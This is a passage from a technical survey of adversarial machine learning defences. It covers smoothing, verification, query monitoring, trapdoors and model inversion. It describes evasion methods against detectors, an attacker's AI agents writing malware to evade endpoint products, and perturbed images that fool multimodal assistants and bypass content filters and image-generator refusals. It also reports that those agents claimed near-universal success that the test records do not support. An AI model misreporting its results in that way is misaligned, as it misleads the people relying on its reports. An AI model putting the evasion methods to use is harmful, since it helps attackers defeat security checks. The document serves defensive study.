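Some methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining a hardened network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, an example on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every image. Hardening may also affect how much a model reveals about its training data, which matters if model inversion is part of the threat model.

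### How far scale helps

Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. RobustBench does not list the model, so the figure relies on their own evaluation. If the figure is accurate, much of the remaining weakness on ImageNet comes from models and datasets that are too small. Most defenders could not afford to train at this scale, but they could adapt such a model if someone released it.

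Robust accuracy may have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scaling study behind the top CIFAR-10 model, which found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some altered pictures within the bound also fool people, so the original label is no longer clearly right and no training method can be expected to recover it.

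Ordinary training on more data is a much weaker defence. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most of the models had no adversarial training. The attacks made visible changes, such as laying geometric patterns over a picture, and used no knowledge of the model. The attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified pictures that an attack turned into errors, fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, the increase of about 18,000 times from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate by only 13 points.

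A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in attack success rate. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two trends do not separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Careful data selection also seems to help. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it.

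### When the attacker changes the type of alteration

Adversarial training protects best against the alterations used in training, and two bounds that look similar can allow quite different attacks. RobustBench uses a Euclidean bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 pictures, which each have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each number by only about 2.3/255. An attacker who changes only one number can alter it by 0.5, which is 16 times the per-pixel bound of 8/255. A model trained without such concentrated changes may not resist them.

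Some protection carries over to types of alteration not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained the billion-parameter model only for a per-pixel bound, but it beat earlier models of that kind by about 14 points under a Euclidean bound. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that a small change to a network's first layers improved its resistance to unfamiliar types of alteration more than its resistance to the type used in training.

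Hardening has mixed results against alterations that follow no mathematical bound. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with dense artificial fog. Three hardened models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary model. But hardening helps on average across many kinds of natural disturbance. One hardened model, trained without extra data, averaged 76.78%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary model.

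Zimmerli and colleagues tried to harden three networks against geometric patterns by adding the patterns to half the training images. The networks then resisted patterns with other shapes, but not those in other colours. An attacker who learned which colours the developer had used could pick different ones.

An attacker who can choose among methods is harder still to stop. Talluri summarises a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker picked the most effective option for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. The benchmark includes strong attacks that a particular system might never face, so the result is more a reason to doubt general claims of robustness than a forecast for any one system.

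### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, whereas leaderboard results give only an upper bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify robustness to input changes within a Euclidean bound.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each input number receives an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. If the winning class has probability *p* of receiving any one vote, then no alteration with a Euclidean size below

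*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

can make another class win. *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and *Φ⁻¹* is its inverse. The certified radius *R* is something the defender calculates for each input, unlike the bound *r*, which a tester fixes in advance.

The formula follows from how little a small shift changes a cloud of noise. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance *d*. The noisy copies now spread around a slightly different centre, but most of the old and new clouds overlap. Whatever the classifier looks like inside, the winner's probability cannot fall below

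*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)*

The winner stays ahead as long as this exceeds one half, which is the case when *d* is smaller than *σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*.

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *Φ⁻¹(p)* is 2.33 and *R* is 1.16. An attacker can lower the winner's probability to 91% at worst by moving the input by 0.5, and to 63% at worst by moving it by 1.0. *R* falls to 0.64 at *p* = 0.90 and to zero at *p* = 0.5.

A radius of 1.16 allows only a small change to each pixel when the change is spread over the whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes them all by the same amount, the radius allows 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.0030 for each, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. A certificate that covered RobustBench's ImageNet bound of 4/255 on every pixel would need a radius of about 6.1. If the change is concentrated instead, a radius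 of 1.16 covers one colour value going from 0 to 1, but not two.

More noise increases *R* for a given *p*. It also hides more of the picture, which lowers *p* and causes more mistakes, so the defender has to balance radius against accuracy.

### Running a smoothed classifier

The defender cannot know *p* exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of votes. A typical procedure for one input is:

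1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and note the leading class.
2. Classify a large number of fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for *p* that is correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius *R*. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because a class that led the first one may have done so partly by luck. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that *p* is 1. If all *n* copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 raised to the power 1/*n*. For *σ* = 0.5 this gives:

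| Copies, all agreeing | Lower limit for *p* | Certified radius *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds less to the radius than the one before. A service that receives a million pictures a day and uses 1,000 copies of each would have to run its model a billion times a day.

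Operators also need to plan for abstentions. With 1,000 copies, the leading class needs about 550 votes before the lower limit exceeds one half. An attacker who stays within the radius cannot make another class win, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system abstains. This is harmless if a person then looks at the picture, but a serious problem if the system lets doubtful files through.

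The certificate also applies to the input as received, which may already be altered. If the original lies within *R* of the received version, the certificate guarantees that it would have received the same answer, but not that this answer is correct. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on pictures with this much noise. A developer can train the classifier on noisy pictures or put a denoiser in front of it. Diffusion models suit the second approach because they already generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The classifier then doesn't need retraining, and the proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about what happens between the noisy input and the vote. The denoiser has to process every copy, but using a single denoising step reduces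 the computation.

Diffusion purification also adds noise to a picture but offers no such guarantee. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients through this process correctly and found that its apparent robustness collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote. Without a calculated lower limit for *p*, a majority vote does not prove that the classifier will withstand other alterations.

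### Formal verification

Smoothing certifies a vote by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Formal verification analyses the network itself and, if it succeeds, proves that no change to the input within the bound alters the answer. It can handle per-pixel bounds directly and adds no computation once the model is running, unless the defender wants a proof for each new input.

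Exact methods can require checking a large number of cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If an alteration within the bound could switch a unit from one state to the other, the verifier may have to consider both. Fifty such units allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Verifiers can rule out many of these early, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is computationally hard even for networks with a single layer, and that exact methods do not scale to large enough models.

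Faster methods calculate a range that each unit's output must lie in and use those ranges to calculate the next layer's. The ranges include every possible output but can be wider than necessary. Suppose two units always output the same number, which lies between −*r* and *r*, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges doesn't account for the two outputs being equal, so it gives a range of −2*r* to 2*r*. Over many layers such errors build up, until the method can no longer rule out a wrong answer even if none is possible.

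Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one such network, which has five layers. Its proven robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its measured accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. No other entry's robust accuracy is known with comparable certainty. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the top model is far more accurate under attack, although its robustness is unproven.

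Verification software can have bugs. Talluri mentions a test suite that found them in three established verifiers. A defender who relies on a proof should check it with a second verifier and attack the model, because a single successful attack within the proven bound would show that the proof is wrong.

Formal verification is currently most useful for small networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of sensors. Exact methods cannot handle a large image classifier, and looser methods rarely give a useful result for one unless the developer planned for verification from the start.

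### Choosing between a tested and a proven defence

For most image classifiers, adversarial training is more practical than smoothing. The finished model classifies an input in a single pass, and the defender can download a hardened model instead of training one. Adversarial training also gives useful results at per-pixel bounds that smoothing cannot certify on large pictures. However, nobody can say how much a better attack would lower its robust accuracy.

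Smoothing is preferable when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, small alterations are a realistic threat and there is time to run the model thousands of times per decision. Someone also has to handle cases where the system abstains. A defender could use a hardened model for routine traffic and a smoothed one for the few decisions that need a guarantee.

Both choices assume that a limit on the size of an alteration reflects real attacks to some degree, which researchers dispute. Croce and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues, regard resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A change within the limit should not affect the correct label, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake by any standard. Croce and colleagues add that robust models have other benefits, such as decisions that are easier to interpret.

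Experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues support the critics. The researchers laid their patterns over pictures without limiting the size of the change, and six people still identified more than 93% of the pictures at every level of difficulty. Most of the five models they compared did much worse, often starting at the easiest level. An attacker who only needs a person to recognise the content has no reason to keep the changes small. Yet the usual limit on changes for CIFAR-10 is large enough to confuse people on some pictures. A single limit can therefore be too strict for one picture and too lenient for another.

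The criticism applies even more strongly to program files, because changing a single byte may break a program, while adding thousands to the end, as in the Cylance case, can leave it working.

Small bounds are still sound for comparing training methods, because everyone can apply them in the same way and a proof needs a precise limit, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular system is safe. The fog results also suggest that some systems may not need this kind of robustness, since a camera that has to work in bad weather could lose more from hardening than it gains. A developer who knows which alterations attackers are likely to use can train on those directly, and should keep some colours, shapes and strengths out of the training set to test whether the protection extends to them.

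## Detecting and disrupting evasion in deployed systems

Even the best hardened models misclassify many altered inputs, so operators may want to add active defences. The defences worth adding depend on how attackers work, and reports from deployed systems describe simpler methods than most research papers do.

### What attackers do in the field

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the powerful algorithms in the research literature with the simple tactics of real attackers. According to NIST (2025), the commercial detector in the paper's phishing study combined several models that each examined a different aspect of a page's image, and passed uncertain pages to security analysts. The study's 100 adversarial examples, which used cropped, masked or blurred images, came from 4,600 such pages.

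That is about 2% of the uncertain pages, but the figure is weak evidence of how common evasion is overall because the sample leaves out every page the detector confidently accepted. The most successful evasions would be among those pages. The researchers also inferred the methods by looking at the pages, so they may have missed subtler ones.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. These detectors compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. They performed 20.7% worse than on the curated datasets that researchers usually use. One of them, PhishZoo, detected 78.25% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93.2% of legitimate ones.

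Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had deleted the logo or changed its colour, and one had rewritten "facebook" in capitals in another font. Deleting the logo works because many of these detectors need it to identify the brand before they can check whether the web address belongs to that brand. Other phishers had removed the login form, which some detectors also look for.

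Face recognition has attracted equally crude attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which several US states used for unemployment claims. According to NIST, the methods included masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure includes only the attempts ID.me detected, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

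*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, a report by the security company Sophos, describes a more elaborate operation. An attacker used AI agents to write malware and test it against endpoint products, which monitor computers for signs of intrusion. Separate virtual machines ran Sophos's product, CrowdStrike's product and, for comparison, no protection. The agents tried techniques from security blogs and reported the results, while people reviewed the work and decided what to do next. Sophos sells one of the products tested, so its account deserves some caution.

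The operation produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. The agents reported almost universal success after several rounds, but Sophos found that the test records do not necessarily support this. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that about 12 agents cut weeks of work to days, and that the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

An attacker with a copy of the product can test as often as they like without sending the operator any suspicious queries. In this case, one of the laboratory's machines had registered under a Sophos customer's account and set off alerts, which exposed the laboratory. A vendor whose product reports back from every installation may therefore notice tests that the eventual victim could not see.

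### A disguised file still has to work

Malware authors have less freedom than someone altering a photograph, because the altered program has to keep working. NIST summarises work by Pierazzi and colleagues on this problem. An attacker can use a gradient to work out how a file's features should change, but there may be no working program with those features. Attacks designed for images often produce feature values that no real file or network traffic could have.

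An attacker disguising network traffic can pad or delay a packet, but cannot easily shrink it without disrupting the connection, and cannot send it before it has been created. A classifier is therefore harder to fool if it relies on features that the attacker can change in only one direction.

A malware detector can use the same principle. Suppose it gives each file the suspicion score

*s = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ*

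where *xᵢ* is 1 if the file contains feature *i* and 0 otherwise. Adding text to the end of a file is easy, but removing the code that does the damage defeats the purpose. If the developer allows no negative weights on features that an attacker can add, then adding them can never lower *s*. The strings that made malware look benign to CylancePROTECT would have had no such effect. Íncer Romeo, Theodorides and colleagues proposed detectors of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018).

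The detector cannot use signs that a program is harmless if an attacker could copy them, which makes false alarms on unusual but harmless programs more likely. The defense also protects only against additions, so an attacker can still remove suspicious features by rewriting the malicious code to do the same thing in another way.

The file has to run to do harm, so the defender can also run it first in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files at some point, however it looks on disk. Malware can stay inactive when it recognises a test environment, and the payload generator that Sophos found was meant to resist such analysis. Even so, the attacker now has to evade a check on behaviour as well as one on appearance.

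### Cleaning the input

Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the input reaches the classifier. Like feature squeezing, it can serve as hardening or as active defence.

In diffusion purification, the system first blends the input *x* with random noise *n*:

*x̃ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the result goes to the classifier. Enough noise should hide an alteration of 8/255 per pixel while preserving larger shapes, but too much may lead the diffusion model to produce a picture of something else.

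Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a network that had no adversarial training, which exceeded the best hardened networks of the time. But calculating gradients through the many steps of purification takes so much memory that the original tests approximated them. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), attacked the same defence with better gradients, averaged over the noise, and reduced its robust accuracy to below 50%. The later attack by Kassis and colleagues also accounted for resubmission, which helps the attacker because each submission gets fresh noise.

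Cleaning is also poorly suited to the attacks phishers use. Ji and colleagues recommend scaling and denoising page images to reduce the effect of small alterations. This takes little computation and may stop careless attempts, but it cannot restore a logo that the attacker has deleted.

### Flagging altered inputs

A detector leaves the input unchanged and decides whether to trust it. Such detectors have a poor record. Tailored attacks got past most or all of the ten that Carlini and Wagner examined, and past the later noise-based detector. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes another detector, ADNet, as resilient to attacks on itself because it runs as a separate module. But Carlini and Wagner's attacks on separate detector networks showed that separation alone does not protect a detector from an attacker who has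 its weights and those of the model it protects.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr showed that anyone with a robust detector could in principle build a robust classifier from it. Suppose a system accepts an ordinary picture *x* and labels it correctly. Suppose also that for every altered version within a distance *r* of *x*, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The classifier then works like this:

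1. Take an input *x′* that lies within *r*/2 of *x*.
2. Search all pictures within *r*/2 of *x′* for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is among the candidates. Any picture it finds is at most *r*/2 + *r*/2 = *r* from *x*, so if the system accepts it, its label is correct. This gives a classifier robust at distance *r*/2.

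This search has far too many candidates to run in practice, but it provides a quick test of claims about detectors. A detector said to handle 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches about 74%. The detector could be a major breakthrough, but it is more likely that its designers tested it with weak attacks.

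These results concern attackers who know about the detector and can make small, precise changes. A detector may still catch people who reuse a published attack without adjusting it. Whether this justifies the false alarms depends on how common attacks are, because when they are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly ordinary inputs. If the system rejects a flagged input immediately, the attacker learns which versions to discard, so sending the input to a slower check reveals less.

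### Recognising a series of queries

A black-box attacker has to learn from the model's answers, and this leaves a pattern that no single input contains. To estimate how the loss *L* responds to pixel *i*, the attacker compares two queries that are almost the same:

*gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h*

Here *h* is a small number, and *eᵢ* stands for a change to pixel *i* alone. In practice, attackers change many pixels at once to use fewer queries, but they still send long series of similar pictures.

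Blacklight looks for series of nearly identical queries. It rounds the pixel values, divides the picture into many overlapping segments and computes a hash of each, a short code that changes completely if the segment changes. It keeps some of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Two nearly identical pictures share many segments after rounding, so their fingerprints overlap. If a new fingerprint overlaps enough with a stored one, Blacklight flags the query. The comparison covers queries from all users, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker.

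Storage is manageable. If each fingerprint consists of 50 hashes of 32 bytes, the fingerprints of a million daily queries take up 1.6 gigabytes. But the operator has to delete old fingerprints eventually, and a patient attacker can spread an attack over a period longer than the operator keeps them. Legitimate users also send near-duplicates, for example when many people submit the same popular picture.

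In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues tested their system against eight query-based attacks. It detected all eight, often after only a few queries, and rejecting the flagged queries kept the attacks from finishing. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), by Feng, Hooda and colleagues, introduced a method that first sends test queries to find out how similar two images can be before the system rejects one. It then makes its queries just different enough to avoid rejection, and replaces any that are still rejected. Adding this method to six existing attacks raised their success rates against Blacklight and similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within a reasonable number of queries.

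The adaptive attack depends on seeing which queries the system rejects. Silently logging those queries, or returning ordinary-looking answers to them, would make the threshold harder to find, although the attacker may notice that the answers have stopped making sense. Query monitoring cannot stop an attacker who develops the attack elsewhere, whether on a copy of the product, as in the Sophos case, or on a similar model, and sends only the finished adversarial example.

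### Misleading scores and changing models

If an attacker learns from a model's confidence scores, the operator can make those scores misleading. Chen, Huang and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022). Most score-based attacks try a small change to the input and keep it if the correct class's lead shrinks. The defence adjusts the scores before releasing them so that the lead appears to grow when it is shrinking. The winning class almost always stays the same, and the adjustments are small enough that the scores remain usable.

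On CIFAR-10, a network defended with misleading scores kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack at 8/255, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence, adversarial training. The defence doesn't make the network itself more robust, and an attacker who knows about it can search in the opposite direction. A second version counters this by repeatedly alternating the direction in which the scores mislead. Attackers can also ignore the scores and use one of several attacks listed by NIST that need only the winning label. These attacks take more queries, so misleading scores are more useful alongside a query limit.

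Hiding or distorting scores also makes it harder to train a substitute model, but may not prevent it. NIST mentions researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute and using what they learned from it against the real system.

Adding random noise to each answer makes small differences harder to measure. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the attacker wants to detect a difference *d* between two scores. After *n* queries for each input, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). For *d* to be twice this size, the attacker needs

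*n = 8(σ/d)²*

queries per input. If the noise is ten times the difference, that is 800 for each input, or 1,600 for a single comparison. The noise raises the price of the attack without preventing it. The repeated queries are also easy to spot, so randomness and query monitoring support each other.

A more drastic option is to change the model itself. Morphence, proposed by Amich and Eshete in 2021, answers queries from a pool of differently trained models and replaces the pool after a set number of queries. The more the models differ, the less an attacker can use what they learned about one pool against the next. NIST notes that a single alteration, applied to many images, can fool networks of different designs, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. If an altered input fools 80% of a pool and the system picks a model at random for each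 query, the input has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 96% chance of succeeding within two. A majority vote among the models would usually be a better defence against an input built against a model outside the pool, but it requires running every model on each query.

### Trapdoors

A trapdoor is a deliberate weakness in a model that seems to help an attacker but exposes the attack, much like a decoy server on a network. Shan, Wenger and colleagues introduced trapdoors in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020). The developer chooses a secret pattern for each protected class, adds it to some of the training pictures, and labels those pictures as that class. The model learns to associate the pattern with the class. An attacker who later follows the gradient towards the class tends to end up at this shortcut, because it changes the model's answer more easily than other alterations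 do.

Before releasing the model, the developer averages the features *f(x)* of many pictures that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature, *S*. During operation, the system measures how closely the features of each input point in the same direction:

*cos(f(x), S) = f(x) · S / (‖f(x)‖ ‖S‖)*

A value near 1 suggests that the input uses the shortcut, and the system flags any input whose value exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using ordinary pictures, so they can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

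Shan and colleagues reported that their honeypot defence had high detection rates against several standard attacks, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. Nicholas Carlini then attacked the basic version in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020). His attack cut the detection rate to 0% without making the alterations larger. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector nearly always scored his adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary pictures. Shan and colleagues amended the defence in response, and Carlini called his break partial because he had not broken the amended version.

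The signature is secret, and the defender can change it only by retraining the model. Trapdoors also depend on the attacker following the protected model's gradient. A phisher who crops a logo does not use the gradient, and an adversarial example built on a different model may also avoid the trapdoor. Trapdoors make most sense where attackers are likely to optimise against the protected model. Trap-MID applies the same idea to model inversion.

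### What an operator can change at once

None of the measures above reliably stops an attacker who knows about it. Some simpler measures don't require a new kind of model, and they also work against the crude alterations that are most common in the field reports.

One defence is to combine checks that use different inputs. Suppose a phishing page has a 20% chance of getting past a check on its appearance and a 20% chance of getting past a check on its text. If the two fail independently, only 4% of such pages pass both. But if both checks examine the logo, deleting it may defeat both, and the figure stays close to 20%. Ji and colleagues found that adversarial alterations carried over between the detectors they tested, so a second, similar detector adds much less protection than the multiplication suggests. They recommend adding text recognition to visual comparison. Blocking a page when either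 check flags it also combines the false alarms from both, which a busy service has to allow for.

Detectors that compare pages with a list of brands also need to keep that list current. Ji and colleagues found that fixed lists go out of date as companies change their logos and layouts, which causes failures even when attackers make no effort to evade detection.

Human review suits inputs that a model classifies with low confidence. In the phishing study, analysts would have had to look at 46 uncertain pages for every adversarial one. That ratio overstates the extra work, because they had to judge the other pages anyway. Reviewing only uncertain cases won't catch attacks that the model accepts with high confidence, so operators should also send reviewers a small random sample of accepted inputs. Without that sample, they can't tell how many attacks they miss.

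Rate limits slow down query-based attacks. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes ten days, but an attacker with ten accounts can finish in one. Limits are more effective when accounts are hard to open, for instance because they require a verified identity or payment.

Finally, an operator can retrain the model on attacks it has caught. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, tested this with a censor as the defender. The censor's classifier tries to recognise blocked applications from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection, and the evader adds padding and delays to imitate a particular allowed application. When the evader could see all the packets in advance, up to 85.7% of attempts succeeded. After four rounds in which both sides retrained, 43.5% still succeeded, compared with 17.8% for the strongest competing evasion method.

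Four rounds of retraining therefore removed roughly half of the best evader's success. The figures are an upper limit, because a real evader has to choose each change before seeing the next packet. Under that constraint, average success was 33.2% on one dataset and 5.6% on another. Wu and colleagues also reduced evasion substantially by having the classifier observe more of the connection and rely less on features that the evader can directly manipulate. Where such features exist, an operator should probably change them before committing to continual retraining.

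The experiment counts rounds, so how long each gain lasts depends on how quickly attackers adapt. If agents can shorten a development cycle from weeks to days, as Sophos reports, a detector updated monthly may be out of date for most of the month. Retraining also lets attackers influence the model, because they supply some of its new examples. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks of this kind to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Someone should check the labels of caught samples before they enter the training set, and test the new model on old attacks to make sure it still catches them.

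### Altered images and multimodal assistants

Assistants that answer questions about pictures face the same attack with different consequences. A user who asks whether a photograph is authentic sees only the original scene, while the assistant responds to something else. For their attacks on commercial assistants, Zhang and colleagues used public image encoders, which convert a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. They altered each picture *x* so that several encoders *fᵢ* placed the result *x′* close to a target *t*, which was another picture or a phrase:

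*maximise Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(t)), with no pixel value changing by more than r*

In most tests, *r* was 8/255. The target phrase for eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, was "fake news". In another test, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities, making nine versions of each photograph that each imitated one of the other celebrities.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the celebrity the attacker chose | Failed to name the real one |
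|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

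Hiding an identity was much easier than substituting a chosen one. The samples were small, especially the eight historical photographs, and the researchers picked sources and targets by hand, so the percentages do not predict success on arbitrary pictures.

Other tests produced errors that could cause more serious harm. One used a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, altered to imitate a prenatal supplement. Five of six models called the product safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The attack also defeated content filters. Two commercial services identified ten explicit pictures with an average confidence above 98%, but classified the 100 altered versions as neutral. Three image generators that had refused to edit the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the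 model and the target.

The attack's failures suggest some defences. Visible text made the attack harder. The drug packages needed alterations of up to 32/255, which are easier to see. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model resisted, apparently because it could read the text. Even after they altered the whole screenshot, a model read the headline correctly when asked what the article said about the person. An operator could therefore have the assistant read any text in a picture separately and compare it with what the picture seems to show.

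Longer answers can also expose an attack. Grok warned that a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, could harm a baby, then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, which the user had not mentioned. Zhang and colleagues suggest encouraging assistants to state their reasoning so that users can notice such mismatches. But an attacker who controls the question can ask for a one-sentence answer, which removes the revealing explanation. An operator could counter this by having the assistant always name the object it identifies, whatever length the user requests.

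GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to identify people, which blocked the celebrity test. This protection was inconsistent, since both models named Elon Musk when given an altered article about a South Korean actor's death. Web search is not a dependable safeguard either, because the altered pictures also misled reverse image search on Google, Yandex and Bing.

Zhang and colleagues showed models an original picture next to its altered version and asked which one was manipulated, and the models correctly chose the one with visible noise. An operator could try this as a detector, but a deployed system would have no original for comparison, and the researchers had made little effort to hide the noise. Like the detectors for ordinary classifiers, it would need testing against an attacker who knows about it.

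Zhang and colleagues do not expect assistants to become robust to such pictures soon, and most of their advice concerns the systems around the assistants. Cameras could sign their pictures cryptographically, which would let a platform check where a picture came from without relying on a model. Platforms could label an assistant's verdicts as open to manipulation, limit how widely they spread, and send corrections to people who have seen a false one. The researchers reported their findings to xAI, which operates Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response.

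## How model inversion recovers training data

The first model inversion attack did not need a gradient. It used a published formula and a few facts about a patient.

### Inferring a gene from a drug dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from personal details, medical history and variants of two genes. Medical researchers often publish such models while keeping the patient records confidential. The attacker has the model, knows a patient's actual dose and some details such as age and height, and wants to learn which genetic variant the patient carries.

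The attacker completes the record with each possible variant in turn, runs the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. They also have to allow for how common each variant is. Suppose 10% of patients carry a marker, and the model's output fits this patient's record with likelihood 0.6 if the marker is present and 0.1 if it is absent. The probability that the patient carries the marker is then

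*0.10 × 0.6 / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40*

The estimate rises from 10% to 40%. If other details are missing too, the attacker adds up the weights of all complete records *x′* that contain the variant *v* and match the known facts:

*weight(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(x′ᵢ)*

Here *y* is the real dose and *f(x′)* is the predicted one. *π* is the probability of the real dose given the prediction, which the attacker can estimate from the model's published error. Each *pᵢ* is the frequency of a value among the patients. The attacker picks the variant with the largest weight. Multiplying the *pᵢ* treats the details as independent, so the estimate can be poor when the details are strongly correlated.

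For one gene, the attack correctly predicted the variant for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained directly on the records to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate. For the other gene, the attack did no better than guessing, because a linear model captures little about it.

### A leak or a fact about the population

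A correct guess about a patient does not prove that the model leaked that patient's record. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection in a dispute over US census data. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. Those studies did not violate his privacy, and he may not have been born at the time. The warfarin model likewise captures a real relation between genes and dose, which also holds for patients who never contributed data.

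Comparing the model with one trained without that person's record separates the two. If the second model gives likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1 in the example above, the estimate becomes 0.05 / 0.14, or 36%. The population pattern then accounts for the rise from 10% to 36%, and the patient's own record for the last 4 percentage points. Training with differential privacy puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on the record's contribution.

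Retraining the model once per person usually takes too much computation, so researchers generally compare people in the training set with similar people outside it. When Fredrikson and colleagues did this, the attack was 3 points more accurate for training patients. Most of its 22-point gain over guessing therefore came from the population pattern, and a small part came from information the model leaked about the training patients.

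*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. A commercial service let users download the trees, along with the number of training examples that had followed each path. The attack used these counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether someone had admitted to infidelity. It produced no false positives among people in the training data but was much less precise for everyone else.

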